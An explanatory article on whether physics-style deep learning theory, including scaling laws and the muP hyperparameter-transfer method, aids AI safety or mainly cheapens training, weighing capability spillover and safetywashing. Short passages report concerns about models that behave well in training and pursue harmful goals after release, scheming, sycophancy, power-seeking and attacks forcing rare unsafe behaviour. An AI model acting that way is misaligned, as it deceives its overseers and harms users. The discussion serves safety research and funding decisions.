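# Does physics-style deep learning theory help AI safety or speed up AI training?

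## What physics-style deep learning theory is and what counts as capability spillover

Physics-style deep learning theory is mathematical work that predicts the average, large-scale properties of neural network training. Like physics, it relies on solvable models, limits and approximations. Some researchers and funders support it as AI safety work because they hope that understanding training will help people predict what it produces. Critics object that the theory's clearest practical results make large training runs cheaper, which helps both careful and careless developers build more powerful systems. Others doubt that the theory matters much for either safety or capabilities.

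### Training, loss and hyperparameters

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights connect layers of simple units called neurons. The number of neurons in a layer is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training improves them by means of a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs fall from the right answers on a dataset. At each step the training program computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves every weight a little that way:

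θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (which points in the direction of steepest increase) and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose before training begins. Other hyperparameters include the network's width and depth, the scale of its random starting weights and the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each step. A bad choice can waste an expensive run, and trying many combinations at full size costs too much.

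Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can write down the exact equations of a training run and record every weight at every step, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Training is still hard to understand because billions of weights interact with each other and with data that nobody knows how to describe compactly.

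### What makes a theory physics-style

Physics-style theorists try to predict what typically happens in deep learning, precisely enough that an experiment could prove them wrong. Classical learning theory looks for guarantees, such as an upper limit on a model's error that holds even for the least favourable data. This works well for simple models, but large neural networks perform much better than the guarantees can explain, so even a true guarantee can be of little use for them.

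In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, the physicist Roberts (2021) argues for this approach by counting interactions. A system with N parts has roughly 2^N possible interactions. A theory with a free parameter for each would need about as many experiments to pin down as anyone could ever run, so it would amount to a lookup table. If at most k parts interact at a time, the count drops to about N^k/k!, and the theory can use a modest number of measurements to predict the rest. Roberts calls this property sparsity and bets that useful theories of deep learning will have it too.

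Simon, Kunin and their twelve co-authors call the emerging field "learning mechanics" and sort its results into five lines of work.

**Solvable settings** are models simple enough to work out on paper. The standard example is the deep linear network, which stacks layers without the nonlinear step between them. The smallest such network has two weights in a row, so its output is a·b·x. Suppose its task is to multiply x by some positive number c. If the weights start equal, the training steps are tiny and the inputs have unit size, the product u = ab follows du/dt = 2u(c − u). From a small start, u grows exponentially at a rate of about 2c and then levels off at c. This gives an S-shaped curve that rises sooner when c is larger. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, under suitable starting conditions, learning in full-sized deep linear networks splits into many independent curves of this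 kind, with stronger patterns in the data learned before weaker ones. Nonlinear networks often show a similar order, learning simple functions before complicated ones, but no general solvable model covers them yet.

**Simplifying limits.** The ideal gas law is derived by imagining infinitely many particles, and it still describes the air in a real tyre. Theorists similarly imagine infinitely wide neural networks, so that they can describe the neurons collectively instead of tracking each one. How a network behaves in this limit depends on how its weights shrink as width grows. If the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, the network is in the "lazy" regime, where each weight hardly moves during training and the network behaves like a linear model built on features fixed at the start. If they shrink in proportion to 1/width, the network is in the "rich" regime, where the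 weights have to move further and the internal features adapt to the data. Lazy networks are far easier to analyse, but real networks do learn features, and the lazy theory often overestimates how much data they need. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is the set of scaling rules that keeps a network learning features at any width.

**Simple empirical laws.** Some aggregate quantities follow short formulas that researchers found by measurement. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. Another concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. In a bowl-shaped valley of curvature λ, each training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηλ), so if λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther away than the last. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when networks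 are trained on the whole dataset at every step, sharpness climbs to about 2/η and hovers there without training blowing up. Later theory showed that it hovers because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Researchers still have no quantitative explanation of the climb that fits realistic networks.

**Theories of hyperparameters.** An engineer can use one dimensionless quantity, the Reynolds number, to predict whether the flow in a pipe will be smooth or turbulent without solving for the flow. Theorists look for similar shortcuts in training, for instance by splitting the learning rate into a constant and a factor that depends only on the network's width. They hope to have fewer settings to tune and a simpler process to study.

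**Universal phenomena** are behaviors that recur across different systems. For example, image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. There is also evidence that large models come to represent their inputs in similar ways, but how similar they look depends heavily on the measure researchers choose.

The list comes from people who work in the field and want others to join it, so it leans towards the successes. Simon and colleagues do concede that theory plays little role in day-to-day practice and that nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws in realistic settings. Much of the work also relies on the belief that finite networks approximate infinite ones, which no one has proved or even stated precisely.

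### Capability spillover and differential progress

Simon and colleagues give scientific, practical and safety reasons for their programme, and the last two draw on the same mathematics. Both appear in the abstract of *Scaling Neural Networks*, a talk at the Fields Institute. It opens with the need for first-principles understanding to ensure "safety, reliability, and efficiency", and its list of results includes a way to transfer hyperparameters between model sizes with "significant computational benefits".

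Capability spillover is an increase in what AI systems can do, or a fall in the cost of building them, caused by research meant to make them safer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls a similar idea "capabilities externalities". The paper compares two new models that both score higher than an existing model on a safety measure. One is otherwise no more capable than the existing model. The other is also more capable in general, so its overall effect on safety is unclear, because a more capable system can do more damage as well as avoid more mistakes. Truthfulness is one of the paper's examples. A model can become more truthful by being more honest about what it believes or by knowing more, but knowing more is an ordinary gain in capability.

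Lower costs belong in the definition because a developer with a fixed budget can use a cheaper method to train a bigger model. "Spillover" is an awkward word for work that never had a safety purpose, but a funder who pays for this theory as safety work faces the same practical question of what else the money buys.

Spillover is not necessarily a reason to stop a line of research. The idea of differential progress, which goes back to the philosopher Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), is that the order in which technologies arrive matters, so it can be worthwhile to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, suggest that research funders could use this principle to set priorities, and they single out AI as a promising area for it. An earlier version of the paper cites low-emission technologies as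 a precedent. By this standard, a piece of theory that speeds up training somewhat can still be worth funding if it speeds up safety more.

It is hard to measure whether a method helps safety more than it helps capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that researchers report a method's effect on a safety metric alongside its effect on general capability, such as accuracy on a standard image test. That works for a new anomaly detection method, but a theorem about infinitely wide networks has no safety score to report, so evaluating it requires more basic questions.

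Judging spillover requires knowing whether theory produced a result or explained it afterwards. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon said that scaling teams at large laboratories first measure a relationship and find an exponent that looks like two. They can then pass it to a theorist, who often finds a neat reason why it is two. Here the laboratory had the practical gain before anyone developed the theory, so the theory deserves neither credit nor blame for it.

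How much a result sped up AI training depends on who used it and how large the gain was. A method that no leading developer adopts cannot have done much to speed up the leading models. We also need to consider the result's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Companies that spend heavily on training have good reason to look for savings themselves, so a saving in compute is probably more likely than an insight nobody can sell to have been found fairly soon anyway. A result's value for safety depends on what we learn from it about how models behave, and we can know how low the loss will go without knowing whether a model will deceive its users.

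### How much time a saving in compute is worth

We can compare the sizes of gains by measuring them in months. The formula below is this reference's own arithmetic, not a published estimate.

It rests on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose the effective compute behind leading models grows by a factor g every year. A new method that cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor s multiplies effective compute by s on the day developers adopt it. Without the method they would have reached the same point after t years, where g^t = s. So the method brings a given level of capability forward by at most

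t = ln(s) / ln(g) years.

Growth in training compute is the better-measured half of g. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses 5x.

The rate of efficiency improvement is much less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3x a year, but bases this on the falling price of running open models, which is only an indirect guide to the cost of training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, compares that figure with two others and puts all three between roughly 3x and 4x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6x, with results from 1x to 50x across the model families it examined. In Epoch AI's *The least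 understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses about 10x when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and says his guess could easily change from day to day.

If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, g = 15. A method that halves the compute needed (s = 2) is equivalent to ln(2)/ln(15) ≈ 0.26 years of growth, or about three months. The table varies the efficiency figure and keeps compute growth at 5x.

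| Compute needed falls by a factor of | Efficiency 2x a year (g = 10) | Efficiency 3x a year (g = 15) | Efficiency 10x a year (g = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 15 days | 13 days | 9 days |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |

Uncertainty about efficiency has a limited effect on these estimates, because they depend on g only through its logarithm. Epoch AI notes that longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 and may reach their economic limit around 2027. If growth slows after that, every saving will be worth more months than the table shows.

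Errors in s are the bigger danger. The factor has to cover the whole compute budget, not just the step that the method improves. If a laboratory spends a tenth of its compute on tuning hyperparameters and a new method halves that, it saves 5% of the total, so s is about 1.05 and the gain is a week. The factor may also change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured efficiency gains of about 8x in small experiments, against a published estimate of 22,000x for the field over a decade. It attributes most of the gap to a couple of changes that improve efficiency more in larger models. Its experiments are around five orders of magnitude smaller than the largest runs it draws conclusions about, so it's somewhat uncertain exactly how much of the gap these changes explain. But a saving measured on a small model is clearly weak evidence of the saving on a large one.

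The formula also assumes that every leading developer adopts the method at once and that nobody else would have found it. The gain is smaller if only some developers adopt the method or if another group would have found it anyway. If that group would have published six weeks later, for example, the head start is at most six weeks and then disappears. The formula also leaves out the possibility that cheaper experiments may let researchers find the next improvement sooner, so it gives an upper bound only on a method's direct effect.

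## Arguments for and against funding this theory as safety work

Funders support physics-style theory for different reasons. Simon and colleagues list a Simons Foundation collaboration on the physics of learning and neural computation and a US National Science Foundation AI institute among the organisations that unite the field. Both support basic science. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) aims to make AI safer, and its Alignment Project, which funds outside research, lists learning theory among its priorities.

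The case for a grant depends on what the funder would otherwise pay for. A science funder would probably pay for other science, while a safety funder would probably pay for other safety research. To justify a safety grant, the theory therefore has to be worth more than that other safety research, after subtracting any harm from spillover.

### The case that safety needs theory

Jesse Hoogland works on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of why neural networks do well on data they have not seen. In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, he uses the history of steam engines to argue for theory. Engineers in the early 1800s improved their engines by tinkering, and raised pressures and temperatures with little understanding of the physics. In 1817 a steamboat boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons select committee then recommended safety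 valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Hoogland says it also asked for long-term research into the physical laws behind the engines. Thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases came some twenty to fifty years later.

Hoogland finds a counterpart in AI for each of the committee's measures. The better iron corresponds to designs that are easier to interpret, the safety valves to guardrails, and the pressure tests to tests for dangerous capabilities. Scaling laws are like the early gas laws, and AI does not yet have an equivalent of thermodynamics. A developer can use scaling laws to predict that a bigger model will perform better overall, but not which abilities it will gain or where it will break.

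One objection is that the committee could recommend valves and wrought iron decades before anyone had the theory. The theory also had an economic use, since an engineer who understands heat can get more work out of the same coal. Simon and colleagues, who also use the steam engine example, say that thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engine efficiency. That's true, but it did explain efficiency, so the story is a precedent for spillover as well as for safety. Hoogland wants more than valves because engineers kept pushing engines into conditions that nobody had met before. He thinks developers are doing the same with AI, and that testing alone eventually won't be enough.

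AISI's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, makes more concrete requests of theorists. It starts from the fact that infinitely many functions fit the same training data but differ on other inputs. The optimizer, the architecture, the order of the data and other factors make a network more likely to learn some of these functions than others. These tendencies are called inductive biases, and in the worst case they could favour a model that behaves well throughout training and pursues harmful goals after release. AISI would like theorists to find a few large-scale variables that distinguish the possible outcomes of training, work out which settings lead to which outcome, and track those variables during a run. Engineers could then intervene before a model developed a tendency to scheme.

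A team that only wanted cheaper training would also pay for answers to many of the questions on this list, such as why some batch sizes and learning-rate schedules beat others, what momentum does in a modern optimizer, and what sets the exponents of scaling laws. AISI includes them because it wants either a good explanation of each or reasonable assurance that the gap in knowledge doesn't matter. That is a fair reason, but the answers would still be useful for capabilities.

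Simon and colleagues give two reasons their theory could help safety. First, they argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the variables worth writing rules about. Second, the theory could support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers in that field tend to assume, for example, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and that only a few concepts are active on any given input. Theorists could work out when such assumptions hold and how the mechanisms form during training. Simon and colleagues concede that their theory is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. The second safety benefit therefore depends on interpretability working.

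### Does average-case theory give the guarantee that safety needs?

Another, more general argument for theory is that safety needs it more than capabilities do. Developers can improve capabilities by trying lots of things and keeping whatever works, because a failed experiment usually wastes only time and money. But safety measures for a very powerful system may have to work every time, including the first, and trial and error can't ensure that.

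*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* supports the premise about working every time. An existential catastrophe is permanent, so no one can learn from the first one and do better next time. The paper measures reliability in nines:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of success, so a system that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four nines. Each extra nine makes a catastrophe ten times less likely. If catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, it also makes the average wait for one ten times longer. A system can be reliable enough for ordinary risks, but according to the paper, no level of reliability is enough for existential ones, so it recommends adding nines indefinitely.

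The claim about capabilities is weaker. A laboratory can easily repeat small experiments but not its largest training run, so the engineers on that run, too, need settings that work the first time. This is a large part of the appeal of tuning small models and predicting how a large one will behave. The need to succeed on the first attempt therefore creates demand for theory in both safety and capabilities work.

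A bigger problem is that physics-style theorists mostly aim to predict the average case, not to produce guarantees. Suppose a model's loss is 10 units higher than usual on one input in a million. This raises its average loss by only 0.00001, so a theorist could predict the average almost perfectly without knowing that the failure exists. A service that handled ten million typical requests a day would encounter the failure about ten times a day, and an attacker could search for a bad input and then trigger the failure at will.

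AI safety concerns are often about rare behaviour that barely affects the average, so a theory of averages could miss it. The steam engine was easier in this respect because pressure, which is what bursts the boiler, is itself an average over an enormous number of molecules. A theory of averages therefore covered the quantity that worried engineers.

AISI accepts this point. It warns in its agenda that safety arguments about average behaviour don't give high assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states, and it treats worst-case robustness as a separate problem. It has a similar concern about some methods for supervising AI systems that people can't easily check. For one such method, prover-estimator debate, the proof guarantees a property such as honesty in all but a small fraction ε of cases, and AISI asks how developers could limit what a system can do in the remaining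 cases.

Average-case theory can still be useful for safety. Developers should want to know if networks trained by one recipe typically pick up a bad tendency and networks trained by another typically don't. A variable that shifts shortly before a network changes its behaviour could serve as an alarm. Both would be useful in a system with several layers of defence. But if safety has to work every time, it requires bounds on the worst case, or at least reliable estimates of how often rare failures happen. Most physics-style theory provides neither, so that requirement is a better argument for funding other kinds of theory.

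### The case that spillover outweighs the benefit

Critics who worry about spillover want safety researchers to do more than report a safety score next to a capability score. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* suggests that, to be cautious, safety research should aim to avoid raising general capabilities at all, because the overall effect of those capabilities on safety is unclear and many other people are already working on them.

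Some safety problems may only appear in more capable systems, so safety researchers might need to build those systems to study them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* replies that there are enough important and neglected problems to work on now, and that safety researchers can study more capable systems once others have built them.

Physics-style theory looks bad by this standard. Simon and colleagues' practical goals for it include better performance from the same compute and data, faster training and less tuning. Hoogland goes further and says that "alignment techniques are capability techniques". His examples are pairs of methods that differ mainly in their data. For example, reinforcement learning improves models' reasoning when it uses automatically checked answers to maths and coding problems, and makes models behave more as people want when it uses people's preferences. Anyone who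 understood how data shapes a network could use that knowledge for either purpose.

The paper does call it simplistic to require all safety work to reduce risk directly, and it counts a better understanding of the field as a legitimate way to influence the future. A theorist could reasonably claim to offer that understanding. The request for low spillover is harder to meet, because supporters of the strict standard count efficiency as a general capability, and the best-known results in this theory improve efficiency.

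#### Measuring safety and capability separately

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) argues that researchers are bad at judging by intuition which safety work is distinct from capability work. It lists plausible arguments on both sides for several areas of safety research, but relies on measurement instead of these arguments. The term "safetywashing" means presenting research as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves other properties of a model.

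They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They used the weighted combination of these scores that varied most across the models as a capability score. It captured about 71% of the variation. They then scored the safety benchmarks so that higher always meant safer, and checked how closely each benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order.

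| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, common in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer in a conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
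| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. By that standard, the first four rows are hard to tell apart from capability tests. A company could train a larger model, score higher on all four and announce progress on safety. More capable models did worse on the last two rows, so a developer can't assume that these problems will go away with scale. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes similar but preliminary evidence from several newer tests, in which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own.

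These correlations compare models, but a funder wants to evaluate a piece of research. Ren and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, it has a correlation of 95.5% with plain accuracy, so it's a poor way to compare the calibration of different models. It may still be a good way to compare two calibration methods on the same model. A high correlation in the table is therefore a reason to distrust a headline score, but it doesn't prove that every method that improves the score is really capability research.

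The answer can also depend on how researchers calculate the score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. When they scored R-Judge by average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, its correlation with a general knowledge test was 71%. When they scored the same answers by how many safe records the model correctly identified, the correlation was 16%, though it had been 85% for the first nine models they tested. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and treat their analysis as exploratory, but funders shouldn't choose research based on a correlation that changes this much with the scoring method and the set of models.

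A more basic difficulty is that physics-style theory has no safety score. A funder who insisted on both scores would often see a figure for the compute saved and none for safety. The missing score could mean that there is no safety benefit, or only that nobody knows how to measure it yet. Ren and colleagues would say that a plausible story about future benefits isn't enough to settle the matter. That is a reasonable objection to the steam-engine analogy, which is such a story.

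### The reply that small speed-ups cost little

Many safety researchers reject the demand for minimal spillover. They agree that bringing powerful AI forward has a cost, but they want to weigh it against the benefit. Put crudely, the value of a piece of research is

V = S − X·C

where S is the progress it makes on safety, C is how far it brings capabilities forward, and X is how much safety progress one unit of that acceleration cancels. Compare a project with S = 1 and C = 0 to a project with S = 10 and C = 1. Under the strict rule a funder would choose the first. But the second is better whenever X is less than 9.

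The acceleration may well be small. At the growth rates given earlier, a 1.1-fold saving in compute equals about two weeks of progress at most. Some who take this view guess that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, overall AI progress would speed up by less than 1%. But that guess is an average, and spillover is probably very uneven. Most safety papers speed up nothing, while a few might matter a lot, so the average is a poor guide to a particular result that large laboratories want to use.

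They also point out how much the strict rule could exclude. Unreliable models are hard to sell, so work that makes models more reliable, or stops them from confidently stating falsehoods, also makes them more valuable. A funder who refused all such work would give up some of the most realistic safety research in return for short delays.

One answer from defenders of the rule is that it covers only general capability, which is different from commercial value. It would allow work on honesty, for instance, as long as the model didn't also become more knowledgeable. This answer helps the case for honesty research but not for theories of efficient training.

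Their other answer is that researchers who estimate S and C for their own projects have career, salary and curiosity reasons to be generous about S. Weighing S against C might be the right standard in principle and still lead to worse decisions in practice than a simple rule that outsiders can check. I find no fault with this logic, but the rule is only as good as the check, and half of the check is missing for theory.

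The two sides also disagree about the best-known precedent, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Critics say that an alignment team at OpenAI used this method to help bring about ChatGPT sooner, and that ChatGPT then drew much money and competition into AI. Their opponents blame the way OpenAI released it. They say Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention. If they are right, much of the damage came from a product decision rather than the research. A theorist has less control than a company over how their work is used, since anyone can use a published formula.

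### The case that theory does little for either side

Both positions assume that the theory works well enough to matter. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan doubted this in his April 2026 review of the paper by Simon and colleagues. He thought they had made a better case that some theory of deep learning would exist than that it would be broad or useful. In his view, the field has mainly produced explanations of what experimenters already knew, and more theory.

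Chan allowed one notable exception, the rules for scaling hyperparameters, of which μP is the main example. But he argued that people could have found even these rules by experiment or by a rough calculation on a toy model. Deep learning engineers had told him that the academic theories were not useful in practice for large language models. Their claim is hard to check because he didn't say how many engineers he had asked or where they worked, and laboratories keep their training methods secret. But it fits with what Simon and colleagues concede about day-to-day practice.

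He was no more hopeful about safety. Unlike interpretability research, learning mechanics doesn't try to find out what a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. In the discussion that followed, Chan compared it with much simpler work on toy models of superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. He said at least one leading laboratory uses techniques that grew out of this work, which he thought had arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory.

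Simon and colleagues anticipated several of these doubts. One is that theorists study systems far simpler than a language model. They reply that a theory of one small part can be useful without a theory of the whole. Their examples are scaling laws, hyperparameter scaling, optimizers and data attribution (estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour). The first three mostly help people train models more efficiently, and only data attribution has an obvious use in safety.

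One objection is that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters. The theory's proponents respond by comparing it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They argue that all three levels are worth studying and that interpretability connects the other two. Psychologists, however, get by without much physics. The comparison makes it believable that the theory will eventually be useful for safety, but it is little evidence of whether that will happen soon.

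#### Chan's partial retraction

A few days later Chan published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had based much of his opinion of infinite-width theory on the lazy regime, which describes real training poorly. He had admired μP but attributed it to the brilliance of one person, Greg Yang, who derived it in the Tensor Programs papers.

After talking to colleagues and rereading the literature, Chan saw that Yang had built on earlier work. A team at Google Brain had studied how signals travel forwards and backwards through very wide networks before training, and some of its results were special cases of Yang's later theorem. Other theorists had worked out the rich regime for two-layer networks. So at least one tradition in the field had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice. Chan now tells mathematically minded newcomers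 to start with this work.

His retraction is narrower than its title suggests. He still thinks that nobody is close to a theory of why large networks generalise, why particular architectures work or which features a network will learn. But he now thinks the field can build on its own results. That is a reason to fund it as science, though his doubts about its value for safety remain.

After reading about μP, one commenter said it might be useful for training networks but didn't see how it could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, since it only solves for settings that keep the size of a network's internal signals stable. Chan agreed that μP by itself is not relevant to safety. The only exception he could think of was that it might discourage people from using the lazy regime as their toy model, though he said they probably weren't using it anyway. He had brought up μP as the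 main, and perhaps only, concrete success of deep learning theory, to counter the claim that the theory never works.

If Chan is right, the clearest evidence that the theory is useful is μP, a method that reduces the compute needed to tune large models. That is awkward for anyone who wants to fund the theory as safety work, because someone worried about spillover into AI training could cite the same exchange. The seriousness of that worry depends on how much compute μP saves and whether the laboratories would have found an equivalent method anyway.

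## Hyperparameter transfer from small models to large ones

Developers can avoid tuning a very large model directly by tuning a small one and reusing its settings, which is called hyperparameter transfer. This works badly with the standard network setup because the best learning rate changes with width. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers at widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network performed very badly or its training broke down. μP keeps the best rate about the same at every width, so a developer can tune a small model instead.

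### Why the best learning rate depends on width

Yang, Hu and colleagues explain the problem with a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes in one number x, passes it through n hidden neurons with no nonlinear step, and puts out one number:

f(x) = (V·U) x

Here U is the list of n input weights, V is the list of n output weights, and V·U means multiplying them in pairs and adding the results. Under standard scaling, the weights start as random numbers, with a typical size of 1 for input weights and 1/√n for output weights. The n products have random signs and partly cancel, so before training their sum has a typical size of about 1 at any width, as it should.

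Now take one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1. The gradient for each output weight is proportional to the matching input weight, and the other way round. The step therefore turns V into V + θU and U into U + θV, where θ is a number of ordinary size that depends on the data and the loss. The network now multiplies x by

V·U + θ(U·U) + θ(V·V) + θ²(U·V)

U·U is a sum of n squares, each about 1. Squares can't cancel, so the sum is about n, and one step changes the output by about θn. If θ is 0.1, the change is about 26 at width 256 and about 820 at width 8,192, although the right answer is the same for both networks.

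Dividing the learning rate by n stops the explosion, but the input layer of a very wide network then practically stops learning. Moving the output weights now changes the output by about θ, which is fine. Moving the input weights changes it by only θ/n, so no single learning rate suits both layers.

μP gives each layer its own scaling. The output weights start smaller, at a typical size of 1/n. Their learning rate is 1/n, while the input weights have a learning rate of n. After one step, the network multiplies x by

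V·U + (θ/n)(U·U) + θn(V·V) + θ²(U·V)

U·U is still about n, so the second term is about θ. V·V is now about 1/n, so the third term is also about θ. The other two terms shrink as the network gets wider. The output therefore changes by about 2θ whether the width is 256 or 8,192, and each layer contributes about half of the change. As n grows, the curve of loss against learning rate approaches a fixed curve, so the best learning rate should also approach a fixed value.

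### The rules for Adam and the tuning procedure

Those learning rates are for plain gradient descent. Most developers of language models use Adam, which rescales the gradients so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step. If a neuron adds up n inputs and all its weights move in directions that match those inputs, its output changes by about ηn. The learning rate therefore has to shrink in proportion to 1/n wherever a neuron sums over the width, and can stay constant everywhere else.

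In a language model, the input weights form the embedding, a table with a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Looking up a row involves no sum over the width, so μP keeps the embedding's learning rate constant as the width n grows. It does the same for all biases (constants that neurons add to their sums). The learning rates of the hidden and output weights fall as 1/n. The input and hidden weights start at their usual random scale, but the output weights start with a variance proportional to 1/n² instead of the usual 1/n.

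μP makes one more change for transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer weights earlier tokens using dot products between pairs of vectors with d entries. These products are usually divided by √d, which is right for unrelated vectors. Training makes the vectors related, so μP divides by d instead.

An engineer who doubles a model's width would therefore halve the learning rates of the hidden and output weights, leave the embedding's alone, and start the output weights at half their previous size. The tuning procedure has three steps:

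1. Set up the large model according to μP.
2. Search for good settings on a smaller version of it, the proxy model.
3. Copy those settings to the large model without any further search.

Transfer works for the learning rate and its schedule, for momentum, and for the scale of the starting weights. It doesn't work for settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout, because the right amount depends on the size of the dataset as well as the model. Yang, Hu and colleagues also transferred settings across depth, batch size, text length and training time, but only the transfer across width had a theoretical justification. The proxy model also has to be wide enough and trained for long enough, and they suggest a width of at least about 256 and at least 5,000 training steps.

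### Where the rules came from

μP grew out of the two lines of work that changed Chan's mind, on signals in very wide untrained networks and on the rich regime. Yang had contributed to the first himself, in two papers with Samuel Schoenholz, whose earlier *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) belongs to it as well. The second, known as mean-field theory, had started with shallow networks. Yang and Hu then looked for a scaling that would let every layer of a deep network learn features at infinite width, and found μP. They published it as a result about infinite networks. The tuning method came afterwards, in *Tensor Programs V*, which presents it as the first major practical payoff of the series. So here the theory did come before the application.

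### The results in 2022

In one early test, Yang, Hu and colleagues compared two ways of tuning a translation model with 40 million parameters, using the same amount of compute for each. They tried either 5 settings on the model itself or 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide, and repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with the proxy and 35.00 without it. The gap was wider among the weaker searches, where the 25th-percentile score was 35.27 with the proxy and 33.62 without it. Training failed when they copied settings from the proxy without μP.

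The best-known test used a 6.7-billion-parameter model similar in design to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The proxy had about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer, and all the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once. The resulting model beat the published GPT-3 of the same size overall and was comparable to the 13-billion-parameter version, though it did worse than both on one test with worked examples in the prompt.

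The μP model used a newer form of attention than the published GPT-3. The team retrained GPT-3 with its original settings as a control, but mistakenly gave it the old form of attention. They also had to train the μP model with 32-bit numbers because training kept breaking down, while both versions of GPT-3 used 16-bit numbers. Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better settings.

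The 7% is the cost of the tuning and doesn't measure how much the tuning saved. Yang, Hu and colleagues say that nobody could have afforded to tune a model of this size directly, so the realistic alternative was an educated guess at the hyperparameters.

### Extensions to depth and mixtures of experts

Developers also make models deeper. Many of the largest models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The 2022 rules didn't cover how to change the settings when a developer adds experts.

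The main problem with increasing depth is that each layer adds its output to a running total, so if every layer adds a change of about the same size, the total change grows with the number of layers L. A later set of rules, CompleteP, multiplies each layer's contribution by 1/L, which keeps the total change similar when the number of layers doubles.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) keep this rule and add others for the experts. They use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that describes a huge population of neurons by how a few statistics change during training. Their analysis shows that training approaches a limit that depends on the fraction of experts active for each token, not on the total number of experts. They argue that rough size-counting, like the two-layer example above, couldn't have established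 this. In their experiments, settings found on models with 38 million active parameters also worked on models with about 2 billion total parameters. Those tests lasted only 1 billion tokens, which is very short for a language model.

They also expect transfer to fail when the active fraction changes, because each expert then sees a different share of the data in each batch. Their experiments partly confirmed this. But developers often want to change that fraction, since adding experts without using more of them per token makes a model bigger with little extra computation per token. The next example changed the fraction despite this expected problem.

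### How much compute a recent large run saved

*Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) describes in detail how researchers at Kakao, a South Korean internet company, chose the learning rate for a large model. They trained the model, a mixture-of-experts with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token, on 10 trillion tokens.

Kim and colleagues first checked that transfer worked. With their version of μP, the best learning rate stayed the same in models from 0.6 billion to 30.7 billion parameters, even though the larger ones had more experts and used the same number per token. With the standard set-up, the best learning rate shifted. They changed the width and the number of experts together and say they can't separate the two effects, so their result doesn't quite contradict that of Jiang and colleagues.

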